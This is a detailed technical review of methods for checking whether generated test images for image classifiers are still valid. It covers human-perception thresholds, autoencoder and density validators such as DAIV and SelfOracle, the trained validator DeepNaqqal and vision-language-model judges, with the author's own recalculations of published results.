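A generator that can change only one feature will miss failures that need several features to change together. This may explain why, in the car-detection results, Mimicry's images were closer to the detector's boundary than those from the simpler version of Detect. Chen and colleagues suspect that a robust detector responds only to coarser changes.

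### Limits based on what people can still recognise

Clamping and truncation take their limits from the generator. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, took theirs from about 2,000 people. They studied eight changes that a camera might plausibly encounter, including blur, frost, noise and altered brightness. Because the same setting can ruin one photograph and barely affect another, they measured the visible result instead of the setting. Their measure uses an existing score called VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information is left:

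$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Participants saw each photograph for 0.2 seconds and said whether it showed a car. For each type of change, the team sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per image. They grouped the pairs by Δ_v and set the limit where people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost, the limit was 0.84, so a model should be as accurate on photographs with frost up to that level as on the originals. The limits ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for blur, allowing much larger changes than the faint noise in many earlier robustness tests.

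A second set of limits marks the point at which people stop giving the answer they gave for the original image, so it needs no correct labels. The two sets can differ a lot. For changes in contrast, the first limit is 0.77 and the second is 0.28. The paper's table gives 0.87 for both brightness limits, while its text gives 0.80 and 0.86. The table is the better source for anyone copying the numbers.

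Limits from one dataset don't carry over to another. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, the limit dropped to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression. Within ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found that the limits stayed stable when they recomputed them from random subsets, but each subset contained 60% of the original data, so some agreement was inevitable.

The limits also depend on the task. People can still recognize a car in an image too blurred for them to tell which model of car it is, so a tester with finer classes than the original experiment used would need a new experiment. The limits are based on averages over many photographs, so an individual image within them may still be unreadable.

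This is still the best-founded limit discussed here for a generator that alters lighting, focus or noise, because it is based on people's answers about the altered images themselves. It rules out failures on images so degraded that people's accuracy has also dropped. It is unsuitable for most latent-space generators, because VIF models a change as a weakening of the picture or added noise and doesn't account for objects changing shape.

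## Checking images against the training distribution

No limit on a generator guarantees that people can read its images, and paying people to check them all is expensive. A tester with thousands of images therefore wants a validator to discard the worst ones first. Most published validators check whether an image resembles the training data of the model under test. They score the image and compare the score with a threshold, and either step can go wrong.

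### Rebuilding the image

A VAE trained only on handwritten digits learns to compress and rebuild light strokes on a black background, so it should make larger errors on other kinds of images. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used this idea to build a validator that later papers call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation). They train a VAE on the model under test's training images, then pass each new image through it to check it. The decoder returns a mean μ̂ and a standard deviation σ̂ for each pixel instead of a single rebuilt value.

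The score, called the reconstruction probability, is the probability density of the original pixel values under these predictions. If the pixels follow independent normal distributions, its logarithm is

$$\log p(x)=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\log\hat\sigma_i\right]+\text{constant}$$

An error of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 2 points at a pixel where σ̂ is 0.1, but only 0.125 points where σ̂ is 0.4. The check therefore penalises errors less in places where the training images vary a lot. The second term penalises large values of σ̂, so the decoder can't avoid the first penalty by predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

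To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues use an outside dataset whose images all count as invalid. Its images must be the same size as the training images, and it must share no categories with the training data. They chose FashionMNIST for MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 for SVHN's house numbers. They score images from both the training and outside datasets, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F-measure reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. The thresholds separate digits from unrelated images very well, but the F-measure doesn't show how they treat damaged digits, which a generator is more likely to produce when it starts from an image of a digit.

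*SelfOracle* needs no outside dataset. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced it to warn when a self-driving car has entered unfamiliar conditions. Its score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image's pixels and those of its rebuilt copy. The tool computes this error for every training image and fits a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the results. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, and the tool sets the threshold so that this share of the fitted distribution lies above it.

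On one set of driving images, the fitted Gamma distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. Dividing the shape by the rate gives a mean error of about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, the value that 99% of the distribution lies below. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% raises the threshold to about 0.086 (own calculations). An image with an error of 0.07 is therefore invalid under the first setting and valid under the second. For a test generator, the 0.01% setting is more lenient, even though it sounds stricter, because it lets more strange images through.

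A low false-alarm rate makes sense in a car. The researchers recorded their training laps at 10 to 13 frames per second, so a 1% rate would give a false alarm roughly every eight to ten seconds (own calculation). SelfOracle also averages the errors of the last few frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger a warning. This averaging isn't possible for separate test images, because they don't form a sequence.

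The false-alarm rate is calculated only from images like the training images, so it doesn't measure how many invalid images the check detects. If the VAE reconstructs a meaningless image with an error of 0.02, both settings accept it.

### Density and distance

Some generative models provide a density directly. PixelCNN++, described by Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, goes through an image pixel by pixel from the top left. At each position it predicts a distribution over the possible values from the pixels above and to the left, then looks up the probability of the actual value. The density of the whole image is the product of these probabilities:

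$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Dola and colleagues used PixelCNN++ to check whether their results depended on the VAE. They set its threshold with the same outside datasets, and it reached the same F-measure of 0.99 on MNIST. But the two validators gave different results on digits from DLFuzz, the generator that adds faint noise. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of these digits for three classifiers and under 1% for a fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Validators that distinguish digits from clothes equally well can therefore give opposite results on generated digits.

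Faint noise on a black background probably explains the difference. Suppose a model gives a background pixel a 99.9% chance of being exactly black and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 grey levels. A black pixel adds almost nothing to the image's negative log-likelihood, but a slightly grey one adds about 18 bits (own calculation). A few dozen such pixels can add more than all the other pixels combined.

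*DeepSVDD* measures distance instead. It trains a network φ to map ordinary images close to a fixed centre c in feature space, the space of numbers that the network computes from an image. The score is the squared distance

$$s(x)=\lVert\varphi(x)-c\rVert^2$$

and the validator rejects an image that falls outside a sphere around c. In their DeepNaqqal study, Maryam and colleagues used the standard setting, which lets up to 10% of the training images lie outside the sphere. That is up to a thousand times the 0.01% false-alarm rate they used for SelfOracle, so DeepSVDD may reject many perfectly ordinary images. For ImageNet, they trained it on the features of an existing classifier, because training on the photographs themselves would have cost too much.

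A sphere works badly if the training images form several groups. Suppose half of them lie near −10 on a line and half near +10. A sphere that includes both groups has its centre near 0, where there are no training images, yet an image at 0 would get the best possible score. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object against varied backgrounds are likely to form many such groups.

### What a discriminator learns

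A GAN comes with a network that looks like a ready-made validator, because its discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what a perfect discriminator would return. If p_data(x) is the density of real images at x and p_g(x) the density of generated ones, its score is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

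This is the probability that x is real, not that it is valid, assuming that half of all images are real and half come from the generator. If a generator produces one clear style of 7 three times as often as it occurs in real data, the perfect discriminator gives those readable 7s a score of 0.25. If the training data contain a few scribbles that the generator never reproduces, the discriminator gives those scribbles scores close to 1.

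The score also gets less useful as the GAN improves. When the generated distribution matches the real one exactly, the ideal score is one half for every image. For images outside both distributions, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and training doesn't determine the score. A test generator that searches for unusual images is quite likely to produce such images.

*DiffGAN* (2024) compares two generators that look for images on which two classifiers disagree. One of them, DRfuzz, alters seed images and keeps only those that a GAN's discriminator accepts. Three human evaluators judged samples of 364 to 382 DRfuzz images per pair of classifiers, and an image counted as valid if at least two evaluators accepted it. Although the discriminator had accepted all of these images, 18% to 25% of the digits and 33% to 42% of the CIFAR-10 images failed this test. The study includes no unfiltered DRfuzz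 images, so it doesn't show how many invalid images the discriminator had removed.

DiffGAN's generator adds a second filter, which compares each image with the most similar real one. To set the threshold, the researchers labelled 1,000 GAN images by hand and found that the invalid ones all had a structural similarity below 40%, so they rejected everything below that value. Evaluators still judged 9% to 20% of the digits and 22% to 29% of the CIFAR-10 images that passed both filters invalid. The threshold separated valid from invalid images in the random sample but not among those the search found, probably because the search finds images that the sample didn't contain.

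### How many tests the validators reject

Dola and colleagues applied their VAE check to tests from three generators, using four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 seeds per dataset. The third generator, DeepConcolic, combines ordinary runs of a network with symbolic analysis of its computations, and started from a single seed. On average, the check rejected 42% of the tests.

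Rejection rates varied widely around the average. The validator rejected every DeepConcolic test. On MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the images in which DeepXplore had covered a patch, but under 1% of those in which DeepXplore had blacked out small squares. For DeepXplore's lighting changes, the rejection rates were 94% and 63% for two of the classifiers and under 1% for the other two.

The 42% is the share of images that were unfamiliar, and the study did not test whether people could read them. There is good reason to think people could read the DLFuzz images, because in Riccio and Tonella's later comparison, DAIV rejected 59 DLFuzz digits that both assessors had accepted.

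The study also measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set value on at least one test. Some generators try to increase it, much as programmers try to run every line of a program during testing. Dola and colleagues used this measure and three finer versions of it to compare tests that the VAE rejected with tests it accepted. In 72% of the comparisons, the rejected tests had equal or higher coverage. In one example, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests covered 69.2% of a small network's neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 80.8%. Aiming for high coverage could therefore lead a tester to favor images that the VAE rejects.

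The 72% overstates the effect. DeepConcolic accounts for 32 of the 96 comparisons, and it had no accepted tests, so the coverage of its rejected tests could not be lower than that of its accepted tests. For the other two generators, the published tables give 38 of 64, or 59%, with 27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz, five of which are ties in which neither set has any coverage (own calculations). The accepted and rejected sets also differ in size, and a larger set of tests usually covers more neurons.

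The comparison can't show whether unreadable images inflate coverage. People accepted most of DeepXplore's digits, so many of the rejected tests that raised coverage were probably readable. The fact that rejected tests raised coverage is still a good reason not to treat it as a sign of quality, since coverage doesn't distinguish useful unfamiliar images from useless ones.

### Putting the validator inside the search

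Filtering afterwards wastes the time spent on rejected images. Dola and colleagues therefore added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective:

$$\text{objective}(x)=\text{objective}_{\text{DeepXplore}}(x)+\lambda\,p(x\mid\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)$$

The weight λ sets how much familiarity counts in the combined objective. At each step, the program passes the image through the VAE, computes how each pixel affects the objective, and changes the pixels to increase the objective. It keeps an image if the model under test fails on it and its reconstruction probability is above the threshold. If 30 steps produce no such image, the program abandons the seed.

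With 200 seeds per dataset, the joint search produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests on MNIST, and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, as DeepXplore with the same filter applied afterwards. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. The gain on MNIST is large partly because plain DeepXplore produced so few accepted tests there, about 36 from 800 searches across the four classifiers, compared with about 191 for the joint search (own calculation).

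The same VAE guides the search and scores its results, so the 5.6 measures how well the search meets the VAE's criterion. The search may also have produced more readable digits, but it could have found pixel changes that raise the reconstruction probability without making the digit any clearer. DeepXplore finds changes of that kind in classifiers, and a VAE is also a neural network. Dola and colleagues say that they measure validity with the VAE. They used PixelCNN++ as a second measure only for the original generators, so the joint search has no independent check. Showing people a sample of images from both searches would have settled whether the digits were more readable.

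A weaker version of the problem arises whenever the generator and the validator learn from the same images. Sinvad generates images by searching the latent space of a VAE. On both MNIST and SVHN, DAIV and SelfOracle accepted at least 97% of its images. They accepted all of its SVHN images, most of which no longer showed the seed digit.

### Comparing the validators with people

Riccio and Tonella ran DAIV and SelfOracle on the images from their survey. They kept the outside datasets for digits and used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as DAIV's outside dataset for ImageNet. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was 0.01%. They report that the validators matched people's judgements 78% of the time and call this a good match.

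The accept-all rule, which calls every image valid, does better. It matches people 88% of the time when averaged in the same way as the 78%, over generators and then over datasets. The table counts each image equally and leaves out the disputed ones, as the study does (own calculations from its published counts).

| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images valid / invalid to people | 459 / 19 | 296 / 70 | 64 / 6 |
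| Accuracy of accept-all rule | 96% | 81% | 91% |
| Accuracy of DAIV | 67% | 70% | 91% |
| Accuracy of SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Invalid images DAIV rejected | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Invalid images SelfOracle rejected | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Valid images DAIV rejected | 138 | 78 | 0 |
| Valid images SelfOracle rejected | 60 | 47 | 0 |

On MNIST, DAIV wrongly rejected 138 digits and SelfOracle 60, all of which people could read. Both accepted all 19 images that people called invalid, 18 of which came from DeepXplore. These may have passed because DeepXplore's lighting effect can blank out a digit, and a nearly uniform image has little detail for an autoencoder to get wrong. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, so their results were the same as the accept-all rule's.

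Accuracy alone is a harsh measure, because a validator that detects many invalid images may be worth having even if it also discards some valid ones. The validators detected invalid images only on SVHN, where DAIV rejected 57% of the invalid images (40 of 70) and 26% of the valid ones. These figures overstate DAIV's ability to tell the two apart, because 30 of the 40 were DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines. DAIV rejected all 76 of the outlines that assessors agreed about, including the 46 that people could read. On DeepXplore's house numbers, it rejected 10 of 16 invalid images and 31 of 52 valid ones, about 60% of each (own calculations). It detected none of the 24 invalid images from the other three generators.

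SelfOracle's detections depended even more on DeepJanus. It caught 29 of that generator's 30 invalid images and none of the 40 invalid images from the other four. The only outline it accepted was one people called invalid. Both validators had learned to detect an unusual drawing style, and many images in that style happened to be unreadable in this survey.

DeepSVDD did no better with the same human labels. In the DeepNaqqal study, its accuracy was 82.6% on MNIST and 79.2% on SVHN, lower than the accept-all rule's on both datasets. In Maryam and colleagues' SVHN results for each generator, DeepSVDD's accuracy equals the accept-all rule's to three decimal places for four of the five generators and is lower for the fifth, DeepXplore (own calculation). DeepSVDD probably accepted every image from those four.

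On a larger set of ImageNet images, the study reports an accuracy of 68.4% for DeepSVDD, 94.7% for DAIV and 93.9% for SelfOracle. It attributes DeepSVDD's lower accuracy to its use of a single sphere. That explanation is reasonable, but the 68.4% figure is doubtful. Another table in the study shows DeepSVDD's accuracy ranging from 76.1% to 100% across the four ImageNet generators, and its accuracy on a mixture of these images should not be below the lowest of the four. On MNIST and SVHN, the overall results agree with the separate ones.

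These results depend on which invalid images a tester uses. In Weiss and colleagues' study of ambiguous images, an autoencoder check ranked invalid images perfectly. A distribution check can work very well on images that look nothing like the training data, but few of the unreadable images in Riccio and Tonella's survey were like that.

### Why familiar images can be invalid

All these scores depend heavily on small details, except DeepSVDD's when it uses a classifier's features. A reconstruction error adds up mistakes pixel by pixel, so faint grey noise across a whole background can increase it more than a missing stroke. PixelCNN++ has a similar weakness. Salimans and colleagues limited its input for each pixel to a window of 15 by 8 pixels above that pixel and a few pixels to its left, in images 32 pixels wide. Its score on CIFAR-10 only worsened from 2.92 to 3.03 bits per colour value,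 which was still about as good as the best earlier models, but the images it generated had no overall structure. A good density score therefore mostly shows that neighbouring pixels fit together, so a picture made of plausible fragments can pass.

This problem is worse with varied datasets. ImageNet contains so many textures that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any photograph. Riccio and Tonella found that the VAE's scores for ImageNet and CelebA overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two datasets well, because faces share many low-level features with other photographs. They recommend DAIV only if the outside dataset differs in its visual features as well as its categories, which is hard to arrange when the training data are so varied.

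Even an exact density may be misleading about whether an image fits the training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on one dataset and computed densities for another. One of them, Glow, is a flow model, which transforms images reversibly into latent numbers, so the density can be calculated exactly. The table shows the average number of bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

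| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A model trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap averages about 3,300 bits per image, summed over the 3,072 colour values in each image (own calculation). VAEs and PixelCNNs showed the same effect, as did Glow trained on ImageNet.

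This can happen because a density is not a probability. The probability of a kind of image is its density multiplied by the space that such images take up, and there are vastly more possible detailed photographs than plain ones. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, nearly every sample lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre, although the density at the centre is e^50 times as high (own calculation). A validator that accepted only high densities would select points near the centre, where samples almost never occur. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) found a similar pattern in newer models. A GAN trained on birds gave house numbers a higher density than unseen birds, and it gave images of a single colour a higher density than its training images.

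The effect did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Dola and colleagues knew about the problem and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them don't have it. This was sensible, but it means that their good F-measures come from easy cases.

Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, rejects the assumption that unfamiliar images should have a low density. Zhang recommends a likelihood ratio, which divides the density under a model of the training data by the density under a model of some outside data, so that features common to both datasets largely cancel out. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that this ratio ranks images the same way as a perfect classifier trained to separate the two datasets. The ratio is the best possible score only if the images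 being checked come from those same two sources.

For a tester, the right outside data would be the unreadable images that generators produce, which a person has to identify by eye. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) moves toward this by combining several image scores with human labels, which worked better than reconstruction error alone.

### Where these checks still help

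A rejection is more informative about a generator than about a single image. DAIV rejected every DeepJanus outline, 46 of them wrongly, but the rejections showed that the drawing method doesn't suit photographs. A tester who changes a generator's settings can also watch the rejection rate and look at some images if it rises sharply.

A tester could also use the score to plan a survey, showing people some images the validator accepts and some it rejects. Discarding the rejected images unseen is riskier, because a readable image unlike the training data may reveal a genuine weakness in the model. In SelfOracle's original use, rejecting such an image is correct, since a car should slow down or call for the driver in conditions its network has not learned. Riccio and Tonella suggest using the validator to filter new images from a latent-space generator and giving the accepted ones to a tool like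 DLFuzz as seeds. They also suggest training the validator on images with faint noise, so that it stops rejecting them.

None of these checks tests the label, because the seed label doesn't appear in any of the formulas. Filtering can even lower the share of genuine failures. Among Riccio and Tonella's MNIST images, about 76% were valid and kept the seed label. Among those that DAIV accepted, the share was only about 69%, because DAIV rejected many DLFuzz and DeepXplore digits, which usually keep their label, and accepted nearly all of Sinvad's, which often don't. With SelfOracle, it was 73%. On SVHN, filtering raised the share from 31% to 34% with DAIV and to 38% with SelfOracle, mainly by removing DeepJanus's outlines. (These are own calculations, which assume that accepted and rejected valid images from the same generator kept their labels equally often.)

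A tester could check labels by training a separate density model for each class and comparing, for example, whether an image is more typical of a 5 or of a 1. But choosing the class with the highest density is itself classification, so the validator would need to be more reliable than the model under test on the images that model misclassified. The GANs in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* classified images poorly this way, and looking up the most similar training image worked much better.

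## Training or prompting a validator to judge as people do

A tester can train a validator on people's answers, since resemblance to the training data is a poor guide to what people can read. DeepNaqqal (Maryam et al., ICST 2026) learns from the labels in Riccio and Tonella's survey. Other testers skip the training and prompt a vision-language model to judge each image.

### How DeepNaqqal learns

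DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, a network already trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Maryam and colleagues replaced its final layers with new ones that classify images as valid or invalid. They trained only these new layers, which use the features that the rest of the network extracts from each image to learn what people reject. Because training adjusts so little of the network, a few hundred labelled images can be enough.

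The labelled images are the reported failures of the five generators, excluding those on which the two assessors disagreed. That leaves 478 images for MNIST and 366 for SVHN. The ImageNet part of the survey was too small, so the team generated 480 new images and had 96 people judge them. Each dataset is split into 70% training and 30% test images, with every generator represented in both.

Invalid images are scarce. MNIST has only 19, so about 13 of them end up in the training set (own calculation). DeepNaqqal therefore sets a minimum size for each group of training images, such as the invalid images from DeepXplore, and fills smaller groups with altered copies. It makes a copy by slightly changing an image's crop, rotation, colour or sharpness, and gives the copy the same human label. A copy enters the training set only if the model under test still returns something other than the seed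 label, so that the validator trains only on reported failures. With a minimum of 100, a group of ten images gets 90 copies. This stops the network from ignoring small groups, but the copies don't add new kinds of damage.

### The comparison with six other validators

The table shows the share of test images on which each validator and the accept-all rule agreed with people. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with newer models, and LLaVA is an open vision-language model.

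| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| Accept-all rule (own calculation) | 0.960 | 0.809 | about 0.95 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |

The ImageNet figure for the accept-all rule is an estimate that assumes DAIV accepted every image, as it did in Riccio and Tonella's study.

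DeepNaqqal beats its best competitor by 14.6 percentage points on MNIST, 6.7 on SVHN and 1.4 on ImageNet (own calculations). The paper's text gives the SVHN margin as up to 0.8%, which doesn't match its table. A later copy of the paper by Maryam and colleagues still has the same figure.

These margins make DeepNaqqal look better than it is, because none of the six competitors beats the accept-all rule on MNIST or SVHN. DeepNaqqal's lead over that rule is much smaller, at 2 points on MNIST, 5 on SVHN and perhaps 1 on ImageNet. The MNIST test set has about 143 images, so the lead there is roughly three images (own calculations).

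The choice of network matters a great deal on the house numbers in SVHN, where a smaller network with the same design as the classifier under test reached only 0.769, below the accept-all rule. On ImageNet, VGG16 is both the model under test and the frozen part of the validator. The validator therefore judges VGG16's failures using VGG16's own features, and may make some of the same errors. A different pretrained network would avoid this.

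Accuracy also doesn't show how many invalid images a validator catches. Let v be the share of images that are valid, t the share of valid images the validator accepts, and d its detection rate for invalid images. Its accuracy a is then

$$a = v\,t + (1-v)\,d$$

The paper's tables report only accuracy, so a tester can't tell from them whether DeepNaqqal misses most invalid images or rejects many valid ones. On SVHN, 80.9% of the images were valid and DeepNaqqal's accuracy was 85.9%. If it accepted every valid image, it caught only (0.859 − 0.809)/0.191, or about 26%, of the invalid ones. But it could also have caught every invalid image and rejected 17% of the valid ones. On MNIST, it could have caught anywhere from about 50% to 100% of the invalid images (own calculations).

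### Does it work on a new generator?

A validator is most useful if a tester can train it once and then use it on images from generators that appear later. To test whether DeepNaqqal can be used this way, Maryam and colleagues trained it on all but one generator and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each generator. DeepNaqqal averaged 0.960 on MNIST and 0.819 on SVHN, compared with 0.959 and 0.809 for the accept-all rule averaged in the same way (own calculation). Maryam and colleagues conclude from DeepNaqqal's averages that it generalises well.

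The result of this test on MNIST was almost inevitable, because all but one of the 19 invalid digits came from DeepXplore. On the other generators' images, a validator can't do much better than accept everything. When DeepXplore was left out of training, the training set had only one invalid digit and its altered copies. DeepNaqqal still scored 0.843 on DeepXplore's images, compared with 0.806 for accepting everything, and this is better than one might expect from one invalid example. GPT-5.1 scored 0.849 without any training for this task.

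SVHN is the better test because it has invalid images from all five generators. The table compares the accept-all rule with DeepNaqqal trained in two ways: on images from the other four generators, and on images from the same generator as the test images. The first column was calculated for this report.

| SVHN images from | Accept-all rule | Trained on other generators | Trained on the same generator |
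|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | 0.605 | 0.737 | 0.944 |
| DeepXplore | 0.765 | 0.868 | 0.908 |
| Feature Perturbations | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| Sinvad | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.919 |
| DLFuzz | 0.959 | 0.849 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.809 | 0.819 | 0.900 |

Some of what DeepNaqqal learned carries over to unfamiliar images. To reach these accuracies, it must have caught at least a third of DeepJanus's invalid images and 44% of DeepXplore's. But it also wrongly rejected at least eight of DLFuzz's 70 valid house numbers and about six of Sinvad's 67 (own calculations). On average, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the tester wants. DeepNaqqal would probably help someone using DeepXplore, but someone using DLFuzz would do better without a validator.

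Maryam and colleagues note that DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD outperform DeepNaqqal on DLFuzz and Sinvad, and see the methods as complementary. But all three score exactly the same as the accept-all rule on those generators, presumably because they accept every image, so combining them with DeepNaqqal would add nothing there.

The last column is the most useful to a tester. The validator reached an accuracy of 0.944 on further DeepJanus images with about 53 labelled DeepJanus images, but only 0.737 with about 290 labelled images from the other generators (image counts were calculated for this report). The gap is large, though the 0.944 is uncertain because the test set had only about 23 images. Sinvad's ImageNet images show a similar gain, from 0.773 to 0.863.

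DeepNaqqal's same-generator score of 1.000 on digits from Feature Perturbations means very little. That generator has only one invalid digit, which was evidently not in the test set, because SelfOracle had accepted it in the earlier study and also scored 1.000 here. The accept-all rule would therefore have scored 1.000 too.

The team also tried smaller training sets. On SVHN, accuracy stayed at about 0.856 with half of the training images (roughly 130), but fell to between 0.818 and 0.826 with 30% or 10% of them. With 10% of the MNIST images, the smaller network scored 0.940, which is not significantly worse than its 0.972 with all of them, according to the study, but is worse than accepting every image. Testers who want to label fewer images should therefore compare the validator with the accept-all rule as well as with its own best score.

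Every image started as a 5 or a pizza, so the study doesn't test whether the validator works for images that started as a 3 or a teddy bear. DeepNaqqal checks only validity, so it should accept a 5 that has turned into a clear 6.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model needs no labelled images, so a tester can use it on a new generator straight away. Maryam and colleagues gave each model one image, a description of what counts as valid for its dataset, and a request for a valid or invalid verdict. The request was the same for every dataset. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero.

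Adding labelled example images to the prompt, which was tried first, made the results worse. The models repeated the examples' labels whatever the new image showed. The study gives no figures, so it's hard to say how bad the effect was or whether newer models still have it. Examples can also give a false idea of how common invalid images are. Two valid digits and two invalid ones suggest that about half of the images should fail, but people rejected only 4% of the MNIST images.

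The models did worse on digits than on photographs, which Maryam and colleagues attribute to a probable shortage of such images in the models' training data. The results for each generator suggest a more specific cause. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on at least 92.7% of the MNIST digits from DeepJanus, Feature Perturbations and Sinvad, but on only 26.3% of those from DLFuzz, which are the same size. People could read all 99 of DLFuzz's digits, so GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected about 73 of them, which account for more than two thirds of its errors on MNIST (own calculations). The models had to decide whether an image was a plausible example of the dataset, and GPT-5.1 may have rejected DLFuzz's digits because of their faint noise.

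Using a different model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. LLaVA agreed with people on 96% of the digits from DLFuzz, but on only 32% of those from Feature Perturbations and 45% of those from Sinvad. GPT-4o agreed with people on every ImageNet photograph from DeepXplore, but on fewer than half of those from Sinvad. A model's average agreement across several generators is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a new one.

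### What to ask the model

Validity is defined by whether people can recognise something from the task, so the model should be asked about that. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) supports this with newer models. It compared four people's average scores for 200 edited images with the scores of several candidate judges. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked the images much as people did when judging whether they followed a demanding editing instruction (rank correlation 0.84). The best judge of visual plausibility, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached only 0.41.

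That judge's plausibility scores were still close to people's on average, with a mean error of 0.27 points. A judge can have both a small error and a weak correlation if most images receive nearly the same score. A judge that always gave the usual score would then also look accurate. This is the accept-all problem again, and a good reason to check more than the average error.

Similarity is also a poor thing to ask a validator about. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), people and language-model judges compared images in sets of three and said which they preferred as a match. A GPT judge agreed with people 60.9% of the time and a Claude judge 54.9%, with kappas of 0.22 and 0.11. A validator asked whether an edited picture is close enough to its seed would probably be similarly unreliable, and its answer wouldn't settle whether the label still fits.

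Leading questions also tend to bias models, as they do people. In *Pristine Models* (2026), researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to check which categories appeared in generated pictures. When they asked about one category at a time, the model tended to answer yes. They switched to showing all the categories at once, with an "Other" option, and told the model to select a category only if it could point to clear evidence for it, then check its answer before finalizing it. They don't report how much each change helped.

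For a digit classifier, the equivalent is to ask which of the ten digits the image shows, or whether it shows none. Riccio and Tonella asked people this question. Unlike a verdict of valid or invalid, the answer gives a label, so the tester can also use it to check whether the seed label still fits. A stricter prompt that requires clear evidence could worsen GPT-5.1's main fault on MNIST, which was rejecting too many images.

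### Checking the label before the answer

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) introduces a judge that checks labels as well as validity. Its generator creates tests for vision-language models, which receive an image and a question or statement. Changing either the image or the text can change the expected answer, and two edits that each leave the answer unchanged can change it when combined.

The judge first sees the seed, its correct answer and the altered input, and decides whether that answer still holds. It then sees the output of the model under test and decides whether the output is wrong. A failure counts only if the correct answer still holds and the output is wrong. The order matters because a judge that has already seen a fluent wrong answer might accept it, or might call the input unclear because the model under test got it wrong.

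The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures. People then labelled a sample of the confirmed failures and found between 88.8% and 94.6% correct, depending on the task. When Duan and colleagues applied the same judge to failures from other test methods, the share that people found correct was as low as 80.0%, so the judge's reliability also varies with the test method.

These results are good, but they cover only the failures that the judge confirmed. If all the failures it rejected were false alarms, the judge raised the share of genuine failures from roughly 75% to over 90%. If they were all genuine, the list was already over 90% genuine and the judge achieved nothing (own calculations). The first case is presumably closer to the truth, but a tester who uses such a judge should also have people check some of its rejections. A vision-language model may well have trouble with the same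 images as the one it judges, and if both misread an image, a genuine failure would disappear from the results.

### Newer models on generated images

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 23 vision-language models on questions about generated images. For each question, experts wrote down what the image shows and, separately, what it should have shown according to the prompt. The models were given the image but not the prompt. This is close to what a tester needs, since a validator must report what an image shows rather than what the generator was supposed to produce.

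| | Accuracy on questions about image content |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.7% |
| Best of five human experts | 80.6% |

Even the best expert working alone did worse than these models. However, some of the questions needed outside knowledge, and the best expert scored only 62% on one group of those. On questions about the main object in the picture, the best expert and GPT-5.2 both scored 85.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.9%. The models also varied widely, and one older open model got 56% of the content questions right, so it is not enough to describe a validator as "a vision-language model".

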